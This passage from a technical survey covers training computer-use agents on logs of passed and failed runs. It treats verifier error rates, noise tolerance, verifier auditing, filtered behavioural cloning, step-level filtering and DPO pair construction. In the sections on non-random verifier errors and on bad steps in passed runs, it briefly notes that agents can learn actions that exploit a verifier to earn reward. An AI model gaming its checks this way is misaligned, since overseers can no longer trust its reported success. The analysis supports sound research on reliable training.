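| True successes kept | 90 | 450 |
| True failures kept | 45 | 25 |
| Kept set that is correct | 67% | 95% |
| True successes rejected | 10 | 50 |
| True failures rejected | 855 | 475 |
| Rejected set that is really successful | 1.2% | 9.5% |

At a 10% success rate, a third of the kept runs are failures, because there are nine times as many failures as successes and the verifier wrongly passes some of them. For 95% of the kept runs to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. The generated scripts in the OSWorld test would do much worse than the example, and only 25% of the runs they kept would be correct.

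An average success rate also hides differences between tasks. If the agent can't do a task at all, every run kept for that task is a false positive. Kept runs therefore tend to be least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a developer most wants new examples.

### Random errors in each method's data

The harm from a label error depends on how a method uses the labels. Filtered behavioural cloning trains the agent to imitate false positives, while false negatives only reduce the amount of data. A false positive can also outweigh a good run, because a failed run that wandered for 50 steps supplies more than three times as many training examples as a good run that took 15.

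DPO trains on both passed and failed runs. If a developer randomly pairs a passed run with a failed run from a task with a true success rate of 10%, the passed run is a real success and the failed run a real failure about 66% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, this rises to 86%. In most of the other pairs, both runs failed or both succeeded, so the preference between them is arbitrary. Fully reversed pairs are rare, at around 0.5% or less.

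GRPO compares every run with its group, so a verifier error can create a contrast between runs that all had the same true outcome. If the agent in the 24-run log always succeeds at task A and always fails at task C, independent errors at the same rates give a 57% chance that at least one of A's eight runs gets a false fail, and a 34% chance that at least one of C's gets a false pass. If seven of A's runs pass and one wrongly fails, the average score is 0.875. The run marked as a fail is 0.875 below average and each of the others is only 0.125 above it, so GRPO strongly discourages the actions in a correct run.

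Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, give a formula for the average effect. Let R* be 1 for a true success and 0 for a true failure. If errors depend only on R*, the expected mark is:

E[R | R*] = α + (1 − α − β)R*

Subtracting the group average removes α and leaves the true difference between success and failure multiplied by J = 1 − α − β. In the example, J is 0.85, so 85% of the difference remains. The scaling step in GRPO's advantage changes this somewhat.

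The best verifier for one method may therefore not be the best for another. On its first set of runs, the Universal Verifier had a J of 0.67, lower than the example's 0.85. But at a success rate of 10%, its kept set would be 88% correct, compared with 67% in the example, because it makes so few false positives. This advantage would disappear at the 8% false-positive rate from the second set, which would leave the kept set only 49% correct.

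### How much random noise training tolerates

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error in some settings. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

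The distribution of errors also matters. In a study of code generation, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean result, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that if all the rewards in a group are identical, they remain identical when reversed together and give GRPO no training signal, whereas reversing only one creates a false contrast.

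The theory predicts slower learning while J is above zero, no learning at zero and learning in the wrong direction below zero. In one experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Slower learning lowers the final score if training stops after a fixed time. In one study that stopped training this way, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of that drop may come from the training setup.

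It is uncertain how far these results apply to computer-use agents. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents. *CUA-Gym* does cite an experiment with ZeroGUI, an earlier system for training interface agents, in which false positives from model judges destabilised training. Random errors can also average out in live reinforcement learning because it keeps drawing new samples, whereas training on a stored log repeats the same wrong labels on every pass.

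Many verifier errors aren't random, which is a bigger problem. The generated scripts in the OSWorld test had a J of about 0.52, equivalent to reversing 24% of marks at random. Random errors at that rate look tolerable, but a script that doesn't recognise an alternative solution fails every run that uses it, so the agent learns to avoid a correct method. Errors that wrongly reward a behaviour are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce that behaviour to get the reward.

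### Auditing a verifier before collecting runs

A developer can find many of these errors before the main collection begins. The cheapest check is to make some final states by hand, including awkward ones, and run the script on each. For task B, the set might be:

| Final document | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs double-spaced, empty line unchanged | Pass |
| Both paragraphs and the empty line double-spaced | Pass |
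| Starting document, unchanged | Fail |
| Only the first paragraph double-spaced | Fail |
| Whole document double-spaced | Fail |
| Both paragraphs at 1.5 spacing | Fail |

XLANG Lab's repairs to OSWorld suggest other variations that should pass, such as equivalent spreadsheet formulas, slightly different shades of a colour and a missing currency sign. *ARE* (2025), a paper on environments for agents, describes a similar test for action sequences, which alters a correct sequence in ways known to keep it correct or break it, then compares the verdicts. These tests are quick but cover only behaviour that the developer anticipated, so the ARE team also labelled 450 real runs by hand.

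The next step is to check that the task works on the machines that will run it. OSWorld's version of task A places the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If LibreOffice has not finished loading, the setup can fail before the agent has done anything. Someone should complete at least a sample of tasks on those virtual machines, under the same load as during data collection.

Pilot runs with a capable agent then show how the script handles real behaviour. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks, saved the final states and compared the script with a model judge on each criterion. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. Automated repair fixed 68 of those within three rounds, rerunning each revised script on the same saved state. The instruction and the expected result should stay fixed during repairs, or the script may be changed to accept the agent's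 mistake. Comparing the script with a judge misses any error they share.

People should label a random sample of both passes and fails, seeing the screenshots but not the script's verdict. The results should then be weighted by how common each verdict is. Suppose the pilot has 200 passes and 800 fails, and reviewers check 100 of each. They find ten wrong passes and five wrong fails, which implies about 20 wrong passes and 40 wrong fails in the whole pilot. That gives 220 true successes and 780 true failures, so the false-positive rate is 20/780, or 2.6%, and the false-negative rate is 40/220, or 18%. Small samples can't establish very low rates. If reviewers find no false positives among 60 true failures, the rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 true failures with no false positives.

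With these estimates and the formulas above, the developer can predict what share of the kept runs will have actually succeeded, separately for easy and hard tasks. If hard tasks would give too many false passes, the developer can repair the scripts, require a second verifier or leave those tasks out. Runs on which a verifier abstains should stay out of DPO pairs and GRPO groups. Counting them as failures is harmless for filtered cloning, but it would make DPO and GRPO train the agent against runs that may have succeeded.

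The developer should then keep the same version of the verifier throughout the collection and repeat the human check whenever the agent changes substantially. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model. That share fell to 17% as the model producing the responses got stronger.

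## Filtered behavioural cloning: imitating the runs that passed

Filtered behavioural cloning, which many papers call rejection-sampling fine-tuning, discards the failed runs and trains the model to reproduce the rest. It is the simplest way to use a pass-or-fail log. It needs no reference policy or stored probabilities and works with ordinary supervised training software.

### The procedure and the loss

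A developer runs the policy several times on each task, keeps the runs with R = 1, cuts them into single-step examples and trains on those. With K passed runs, the loss is:

L(θ) = −(1/K) Σ_passed Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)

The outer sum covers the passed runs, and the inner sum covers the steps of each run. A step that the model already gives a probability of 0.70 adds 0.36 to its run's total, while a step at 0.05 adds 3.0.

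This loss doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *Agent Q* (2024), which applies the same loss to web agents, notes that only the number of training rounds limits the drift. Xue and colleagues mix in general-purpose data so that EvoCUA doesn't forget its other skills, with limited success. After the full training, which also includes DPO, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.1% on MMMU, a general test of image understanding, compared with 78.1% for its base model. They attribute the drop mainly to general data that lacked the base model's style of reasoning.

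### Why cloning is a form of reinforcement learning

Training aims to raise J(θ), the expected pass rate. Since changing θ affects only the policy's part of a run's probability and not the machine's responses, the gradient of J, the direction in which to change the weights, is:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) S(τ)], where S(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)

S(τ) is the direction that makes the actions in run τ more likely. With N fresh runs on a task, the estimate is:

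∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ RᵢSᵢ = (K/N) × (1/K) Σ_passed Sᵢ

Failed runs contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The average over passed runs on the right is the direction in which the cloning loss moves the weights. Cloning and the policy gradient therefore move the weights in the same direction and differ only by the factor K/N, the measured pass rate, as long as the runs come from the policy being trained.

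Suppose task B, the line-spacing task, depends on one decision. The policy opens the Format menu with probability 0.25 and then always passes. Otherwise it opens the wrong panel and always fails. A single weight θ controls this probability through the logistic function, so the pass rate is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The true gradient of p is p(1 − p) = 0.1875. Each passed run has S = 1 − p = 0.75, and multiplying S by the pass rate of 0.25 also gives 0.1875.

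The six failed runs each have S = −0.25, so S sums to zero over all eight runs. The sum is zero on average for any policy sampling its own runs. GRPO uses this to learn from failures, but cloning does not.

With several tasks, the averaging matters. If the developer pools all passed runs, and each task had the same number of attempts, the gradient is that of the average pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over the passed runs within each task gives the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate instead:

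∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

This gives a task with a 10% pass rate nine times the weight of one with a 90% pass rate. With a finite number of runs, the match is only approximate, partly because a task with no passes contributes nothing.

### Old runs and stronger teachers

After the first update, the stored runs no longer come from the current policy. Suppose training has raised the probability of opening the Format menu from 0.25 to 0.5. The true gradient is now 0.25. The stored runs still have a pass rate of 0.25, and each passed run now has S = 0.5, so the estimate is only 0.125. Multiplying by the importance ratio, 0.5/0.25 = 2, corrects the estimate to 0.25.

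Here only the size of the update is wrong, but the direction can be wrong too. If the old policy usually passed by using the menu and seldom by using a key combination, most of the passing runs in the log will use the menu. Training on them would pull a newer policy that has come to prefer the key combination back towards the menu, even if both methods work equally well.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof of what cloning still achieves in this situation. Let μ be the behaviour policy and u the ratio of a run's probability under the current policy to its probability under μ. Since u is never less than 1 + log u:

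J(θ) = E_μ[uR] ≥ E_μ[R(1 + log u)]

Apart from terms that don't depend on θ, the right-hand side is the cloning objective. Cloning therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound is exact when the two policies are the same, but it loosens quickly over long runs. If the new policy makes each of 30 actions 10% more likely, u is about 17, while its lower bound, 1 + log u, is only 3.9. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a fix by Qin and Springenberg, who weight the loss by the importance ratio and clip extreme weights.

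The bound also explains why repeated rounds can work. With unlimited runs and an exact fit, cloning the passed runs can't lower the pass rate on the training tasks, and the developer can then collect fresh runs and repeat. This loop is a version of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. The hidden variable here is the successful run. One stage samples runs and keeps the successful ones, and the other fits the policy to them.

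Reward-weighted regression, an older method from robot control, weights each logged action by the reward that followed, which is the same as filtered cloning when rewards are 0 or 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes cloning this way and groups the language-model methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM with it. It also notes that removing failed runs makes training stable, because the remaining objective has an upper limit.

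The link to the policy gradient is weaker when the runs come from a stronger teacher. *GFT* (2026) notes that the loss is then averaged over the expert's data rather than the student's own samples. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites this kind of imitation as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for matching the expert's output exactly, multiplied by one over the student's probability of producing that output. An output with a probability of 1% therefore gets a weight of 100. When a model clones its own runs, its unlikely actions are also rare in the data, which balances their large weights, but a teacher may take those actions often.

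The paper identifies this weight as a key reason why imitation generalises worse than reinforcement learning. Its fix multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token. This prevents extreme updates, but it also slows learning from moves the student would rarely make, which are often the reason for using a teacher.

### What remains of the 24 runs

At 30 steps per run, task A's eight passed runs supply 240 training examples, B's two supply 60, and C supplies none. The method discards the fourteen failures, including any useful work in them.

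A's runs make up a large share of the data, but the agent may learn little from them. If the agent always passes A, the true gradient on A is zero, so the eight runs contribute only sampling noise to the first update. Over repeated epochs, the agent moves closer to those eight runs and may lose other ways of doing the task. This bias towards easy tasks gets worse over several rounds, because tasks the agent has learned supply more and more of the data.

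A per-task cap limits how many passed runs each task can supply. A cap of two leaves two runs each from A and B, or 120 step examples. Alternatively, the developer can keep all ten runs and weight each of A's by 1/8 and each of B's by 1/2. This matches the per-task averaging in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which reports gains over GRPO from a related method on mathematical problems. Those experiments used only fresh runs, so they don't test caps on a stored log.

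Both methods increase the influence of verifier errors. Suppose B has a true success rate of 10% and the verifier has the error rates from the earlier example, so that a third of B's kept runs are really failures. If A's kept runs are all correct, raising B's share of the training data from a fifth to a half increases the proportion of failed runs from about 7% to 17%.

Caps can also keep data recent. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, Zhou and colleagues store only the eight latest successful runs for each task and use them when a new group of runs contains no passes.

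Caps and weights can't produce a successful run for C, but more attempts might. Xue and colleagues set several sampling budgets for each task, with a lower required pass rate at each larger budget, and stop at the first budget where the agent meets the requirement. With invented numbers, the rule might require a 75% pass rate after eight runs, 50% after 16 and 20% after 32, with a maximum of 64 runs. A would stop after eight runs. B, with a 25% pass rate, would stop after 32 with about eight passes, and C would use all 64.

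If the agent passes C one time in twenty, eight runs have a 34% chance of including a pass and 64 runs have a 96% chance. But if C is impossible and the verifier wrongly passes 5% of failures, 64 runs also have a 96% chance of including at least one false pass. Sampling more runs on hard tasks therefore requires a stricter verifier. It also requires live desktops, so a developer with only a fixed log can't do it.

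### Bad steps in passed runs

Filtering by outcome removes an action only to the extent that the action causes failure. For a given history h, Bayes' rule gives the frequency of action a among passed runs:

P(a | h, pass) = μ(a | h) × P(pass | h, a) / P(pass | h)

Suppose half of all runs that reach a certain screen pass. The agent makes a pointless click there 20% of the time, and 45% of those runs still pass. The click then makes up 18% of the actions at that point in the passed runs, so filtering has hardly reduced it. Filtering also makes an action more common if it raises the chance of a pass by exploiting the verifier.

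EvoCUA uses a judge model to find redundant steps in passed runs and masks them out of the loss. Xue and colleagues found that models trained without this filtering gave conflicting actions for the same state, in addition to the loops described earlier. They don't report the gain from masking alone. The whole cloning stage, including masking, added 3.13 percentage points on OSWorld for EvoCUA-32B and 3.69 for a version built on the larger OpenCUA-72B.

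He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Scalable Data Synthesis for Computer Use Agents with Step-Level Filtering*. They ran OpenAI's computer-use model 16 times on each of 1,326 web tasks, and a GPT-4o judge passed about 13,300 of the 21,000 runs. The resulting dataset, WebSTAR, has 100,000 graded steps.

A second model, o4-mini, graded each step from 0 to 10. It used the recent screenshots and a close-up of the click target to judge whether the action helped. It also compared the action with three alternatives it generated, and lowered the grade if any was clearly better. Only steps graded above 5 counted towards the loss, but the rest stayed in the history.

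Fewer than half the steps in the passed runs met this standard. In the direct comparison, a 7-billion-parameter student passed 29.9% of tasks on the web benchmark WebVoyager when trained on all 97,000 steps, and 39.6% when trained on only the 46,000 good ones. The paper also reports 43.3% and 47.0% for the filtered 7B model, so the gap is more informative than either score. A 32B student also improved on two other benchmarks, from 14.5% to 20.4% on Mind2Web-Live and from 14.5% to 23.8% on Online-Mind2Web.

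The grading was fairly rough. People agreed with o4-mini on 73 of 100 steps, and rejected 11 of the 47 it had accepted. The cutoff mattered little from 4 upward. With equal amounts of data, the score was 29.7% at a cutoff of 2, 40.2% at 4 and between 41% and 44% at 5, 6 and 8. A 7B grader trained to copy o4-mini also worked, at lower cost. On a separate pool of data, the 7B student scored 27.0% when trained on all steps, 38.4% on the steps o4-mini selected and 35.4% on those the smaller grader selected.

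Grading the steps may have helped partly by correcting the first filter's errors. He and colleagues selected whole runs with the same general kind of judge that wrongly passed 45% to 60% of failed web runs in tests by Rosset and colleagues. Many of the kept runs may therefore have been failures, and grading their steps would have removed some of the mistakes. A similar judge also scored the trained students, so the absolute success rates may be too high.

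### Recovering useful steps from failures

If individual steps can be graded, there is less reason to discard a whole failed run. Zhou and colleagues use a model judge to identify the correct steps before a failed run's first mistake, and they keep those steps. If a run on task B goes wrong at step 12, its first 11 steps can still be used as training examples.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, keep good steps from after the error as well. They worked with software-engineering agents, which edit code and don't use screenshots. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each step of 5,000 failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a cost of $660, and training masked only the harmful steps. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by a 32B student:

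| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs, all steps | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed runs, all steps | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passed runs, all steps | 30.9% |
| 5,000 passed runs, plus 5,000 failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both sets, harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4% |

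Training on failed runs alone produced most of the improvement over the base model. Evidently, much of what the student learned from its teacher didn't depend on whether the run succeeded, such as how to use the tools and search through code. A student that already has those skills would probably gain much less from failed runs.

Training on the passed runs and the masked failures scored 1.3 points higher than training on the passed runs alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The combined set had twice as many runs, but adding the same failures without masks lowered the score.

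Extending the masks to the passed runs also lowered the score, whereas masking passed runs helped a great deal in WebSTAR. Poor labels may be one reason. Checked against human labels, the critic found only 28% of harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not harmful. In passed runs, where real mistakes are probably rarer, such a critic may remove more good steps than bad ones. The two experiments also tested very different filters, since the masks covered only 4% of steps in the passed runs, compared with more than half in WebSTAR. Random variation may also play a part, as two training runs with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points.

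If the environment can be reset, a developer can replace the failed part of a run. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that call software tools without using the screen. Each task consists of sub-tasks, typically 20, each with its own verifier. If the teacher fails a sub-task, the system restores the databases, files and conversation to their state before it and tries again. Once every sub-task has passed, the system joins the successful segments into one training run.

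This can save a lot of work. If each of 20 sub-tasks has a 90% chance of success, a complete run has a 12% chance of passing, and four complete runs have a 40% chance of including at least one pass. Allowing four attempts at each sub-task instead raises the chance of completing the whole task to 99.8%.

Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same number of accepted runs, so their result reflects the value of the data rather than the higher yield. Resampling sub-tasks, with up to three retries, scored 1.85 points higher than whole-run filtering on the benchmark Toolathlon-Verified and 2.17 points higher on AutomationBench. Scores on Claw-Eval were nearly equal. Whole-run filtering may favour tasks with no difficult stage, which would explain why training on its runs helped less.

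Virtual machines make something similar possible on desktops. To prepare EvoCUA's initial training data, Xue and colleagues restored failed runs to the state before a critical error and sampled new continuations at high temperature. They kept only cases where the restored state matched the original, because desktops don't always behave the same way twice. A developer working from stored logs can do this only if they saved the machine's state during the run or can reproduce it by repeating the actions.

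### Repeating the process

Xue and colleagues tested three rounds of cloning on an early version of their OpenCUA-72B agent, without the initial training stage or DPO:

| Round | Training samples | Starting model | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | OpenCUA-72B | +2.61 points |
| 2 | 226,000 | Model from round 1 | +6.79 points |
| 3 | 1 million, combined from three rounds | OpenCUA-72B | +8.12 points |

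From the first round to the second, the data grew about elevenfold and the gain rose by 4.2 points. From the second to the third, the data grew about 4.4-fold and the gain rose by 1.3 points. This looks like diminishing returns, even allowing for the smaller increase in data. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data, because round 2 continued from the model trained in round 1, while round 3 started again from the original model. The later data also came from improved policies. A controlled test would train the same starting model on samples of different sizes from the same pool.

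The third round also complicates Xue and colleagues' argument for strictly on-policy data, which rests on the hypothesis that other data disrupts what the model has already learned. Their best result came from training the original model on runs that included those of its improved successors. These successors were closely related to the original model, so their runs may have been easier for it to learn from than a different system's.

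A model that clones only its own passes must also pass occasionally to have runs to learn from. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the chance of passing on one attempt from the chance of passing at least once in N attempts. Cloning helps close the gap between the two. Zhou and colleagues also add runs from people and other agents in every round to raise the chance of passing at least once.

### Fara-1.5: supervised training alone

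Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5, Microsoft's family of web agents, using a strong teacher and no reinforcement learning. The models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, were trained on GPT-5.4 runs that passed the three verifiers described earlier. By May 2026, the pipeline had collected about 1.57 million steps. These steps made up about 85% of the training data, and most of the rest taught the models to locate items on a screen and answer questions about images.

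| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager | WebTailBench v1.5, final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (previous generation) | 34.1% | 73.5% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 4B | 57.3% | 80.8% | 27.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | 63.4% | 86.6% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 27B | 72.3% | 89.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 teacher | 83.4% | 93.4% | 57.4% |

The 27B model reached 87% of its teacher's score on Online-Mind2Web and 70% on WebTailBench, which covers less common kinds of web task. It outscored OpenAI's Operator (58.3%) on Online-Mind2Web, though Operator dates from early 2025. Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as an approximate ceiling for this kind of training. A student could in principle exceed it, because the filters remove the teacher's failures, but none of the three models did.

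The base model, teacher, tasks and verifiers all changed between Fara-7B and Fara-1.5. Awadallah and colleagues don't report a version trained on unfiltered runs, so it isn't clear how much the filters contributed.

The developers also adapted the teacher to its students. They prohibited GPT-5.4 from skipping several pages by writing a complicated web address, because smaller models find this hard to copy and the resulting runs contain little practice with the interface. They also replaced a team of agents with a single agent that used nearly the same actions as the students. This made the runs easier to learn from and raised the teacher's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 67% to 83%, so more runs were available for training.

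The choice of environments also had a large effect. Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, passed 18.8% of new tasks in six simulated services, such as email and calendars. The 9B version of Fara-1.5, which had trained on other tasks in those services, passed 71.8%, compared with the teacher's 79.4%. In a separate experiment, the team built copies of four real websites and added runs from those copies to a small training set. The student's success rate on the real sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%.

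## DPO: learning from passed and failed runs in pairs

Filtered cloning discards most of the useful information in failed runs, including which of the agent's own likely actions to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses failures by comparing two responses to the same situation, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for human preferences between written answers. With agent logs, the verifier's marks replace the human judgements.

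### The loss and its derivation

Write c for the context, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. When the pair compares single steps, each response is a thought and an action. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)), where Δ = log π_θ(y | c) − log π_ref(y | c)

Here σ is the logistic function from the cloning example, and Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference policy.

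Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response gains 2 nats and the rejected one loses 1. The gap is then 3 nats, so σ(0.1 × 3) is 0.574 and the loss falls to 0.554. The strength of the next update is proportional to 1 − 0.574, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

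The loss comes from a standard reinforcement-learning objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

E[r(c, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the model's own responses. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(y | c) = π_ref(y | c) e^(r(c, y)/β) / Z(c)

The normalising term Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly for a language model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

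r(c, y) = β log(π*(y | c)/π_ref(y | c)) + β log Z(c)

The Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons gives the probability of preferring y_w to y_l as σ(r(c, y_w) − r(c, y_l)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(c) term, so it cancels. Replacing π* with π_θ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. Training therefore needs no separate reward model and no new runs. It doesn't need the log's stored probabilities either, because the developer can compute the reference probabilities by running the frozen reference model on the stored responses.

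Pass-or-fail marks don't quite fit this derivation. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model would give the pass only a 73% chance of being preferred, and the best policy would have a gap of 1/β, or 10 nats when β is 0.1. In logged pairs the pass is always preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 10 nats. How far the model drifts then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as β.

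### Why both responses need the same context

If the preferred response comes from context c and the rejected one from context c′, the difference in rewards includes the term β(log Z(c) − log Z(c′)), which the DPO loss leaves out.

Suppose two screens each have one correct action, which earns a reward of 1, while any other action earns 0. The reference policy chooses correctly 90% of the time on the easy screen and 10% on the hard one. With β at 0.1, the best policy chooses correctly almost every time on both. The correct action's log-probability rises by about 0.1 nats on the easy screen and 2.3 on the hard one. The two actions are equally good, but their changes differ by 2.2 nats, which is exactly the difference between the two values of log Z. Under a loss that compared these changes directly, the correct action on the hard screen would look better only because the screen is harder.

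A method that breaks this rule can still work. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, trained a small network to look up insurance rules. They paired actions from better and worse runs by position, the third with the third for example, even though the states differed. The network matched cloning's 92% accuracy with about half as many lookups. They acknowledge that the method assumes good actions in winning runs are preferable regardless of the rest of the run. That is less plausible on a desktop, where the third action of one run may be a click in a menu that the other run never opened.

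### Whole-run pairs

Only task B in the 24-run log can supply pairs. Its two passes and six failures make 2 × 6 = 12 pairs from only eight different runs. Each passed run appears in six pairs, so any peculiarity in either one, including any shortcut it took, has a large influence on training.

All eight runs start from the same instruction and the same machine snapshot, so DPO can treat a whole run as one long response to a shared context. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to derive a loss over whole runs, with one normalising term per task. The derivation is exact if the machine always responds the same way to the same actions. Otherwise, reaching the ideal distribution of runs could require changing the machine's responses, which training can't do.

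Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from rewards at each step. The normalising term then depends on the state, and two runs pass through different states. Their remedy penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action, which leaves a single constant Z. Since a longer run would contain more copies of that constant, they also adjust for length. Step t of a run with T steps, counting from zero, gets the weight:

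φ(t, T) = γᵗ(1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γᵀ)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and 30 steps, the first step has a weight of 1, the eleventh 0.32 and the last 0.005, so a mistake in saving the file at the end would hardly count. Shi and colleagues describe their loss as a good approximation, since in general no loss can optimise the objective exactly in changing environments.

Neither derivation solves credit assignment. The log-probability of a run is a sum over its steps, so ordinary whole-run DPO pushes up every step of the passed run and pushes down every step of the failed one, including the many correct ones. If both runs begin with the same thought and action on the same screen, the two pushes cancel for that step. After the runs diverge, a good action in the failed run may have no counterpart in the passed one, in which case training makes it less likely.

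Failed runs also tend to be longer. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that failures took 2.8 times as many steps as successes for EvoCUA-8B, and 2.5 times as many for Qwen3-VL-8B. If a passed run takes 14 steps, the failure paired with it might take 35. Some of the extra steps are repeated clicks that should become less likely, but others are reasonable attempts to recover, and DPO trains against both.

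Training on whole runs over several rounds can undo earlier gains. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a text-based research agent in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, pairing a stronger model's successful runs with the agent's own failed ones. On the easiest questions, the agent's performance improved at first but was below its starting level by the third round. They attribute the decline to penalising the correct steps in failed runs.

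### EvoCUA's two kinds of step pair

Pairing single steps limits the comparison to one decision. In EvoCUA, Xue and colleagues take a failed run and look for a successful reference run on the same task or an equivalent one. They then find the "critical deviation step", the first step where the two runs take different actions even though their machines are in functionally equivalent states.

Suppose two runs on task B have both selected the paragraphs and opened the Format menu. The successful run clicks "Paragraph" and the failed one clicks "Page Style". The method builds up to two pairs from this point:

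| | Context | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action correction | The Format menu is open | Choose "Paragraph" | Choose "Page Style" |
| Reflection | The Page Style window has opened by mistake | Notice the wrong window, cancel and return to the menu | Carry on changing page settings |

For the action-correction pair, a vision-language model matches the failed step to a nearby part of the successful run and carries over the thought and action from that part. If nothing matches, a general model writes a new response from the screenshot. The original and corrected responses are both conditioned on the failed run's history and screen, so the normalising term cancels.

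The reflection pair covers the step after the mistake. The rejected response is what the agent actually did next. The preferred response is a synthetic one that describes the unexpected screen and plans a way back. Imitating clean successful runs would give the agent little practice at recovering from mistakes, because those runs seldom reach the wrong window.

If every failure on task B has a usable deviation, the six failed runs supply six pairs of each kind, again making 12 pairs, but each covers one step rather than a whole run. Task C might also supply some if the log had a success on an equivalent task. This stage added 3.21 percentage points on OSWorld for EvoCUA-32B and 3.02 for the version built on OpenCUA-72B, but Xue and colleagues don't separate how much each kind of pair contributed.

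The weakness is that the first difference may not be the cause of the failure. Suppose the successful run opens the paragraph settings from the menu and the failed run opens them with a right-click. Both actions are fine, and the real mistake may come ten steps later. Training on the pair would then teach the agent to avoid right-clicking for no reason. The method as described also doesn't execute the synthetic recovery plan before training, so the plan may not work.

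### Pairs from passed runs alone

Step pairs don't always require a failed run. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) build them from successful demonstrations alone. At each step, they sample four possible actions from the model being trained and discard any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's. The most probable of the rest becomes the rejected response, and the expert's action is the preferred one. They never execute the sampled actions, so the method works on stored data. They resample the rejected actions up to five times during training, because the model's likely mistakes change as it learns.

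On the 24-run log, this method could produce pairs from task A's eight passed runs, which whole-run DPO can't use, but it still couldn't use task C. The risk is greater on desktops than with software tools, where two calls are equivalent if they have the same name and arguments. A click and a keyboard shortcut can look different but have the same effect, and the method would reject whichever one the demonstration didn't use.

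If every preferred response comes from another model and every rejected one from the agent, DPO can also learn to tell them apart by phrasing or format without learning which action is better. To counter this, Chen and Yuille show both responses in the same format and vary that format between updates. Without these variations and a related one that adds corrected mistakes to the history, a 2-billion-parameter model's score fell from 85.5% to 76.6% on altered tool-use tasks, but only from 90.9% to 88.0% on the original tasks.

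### Confirming that the alternative works

Li and colleagues' method, Critical Step Optimization, tests a proposed correction by running it. It begins with the agent's failed runs and has four stages:

1. At every step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
2. A process reward model, which scores single steps, rates the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Here it is also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a scoring rubric.
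3. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. The system replaces the original action with each high-scoring alternative, then lets the agent itself continue to the end. If the new run succeeds, the alternative and the original action form a pair.

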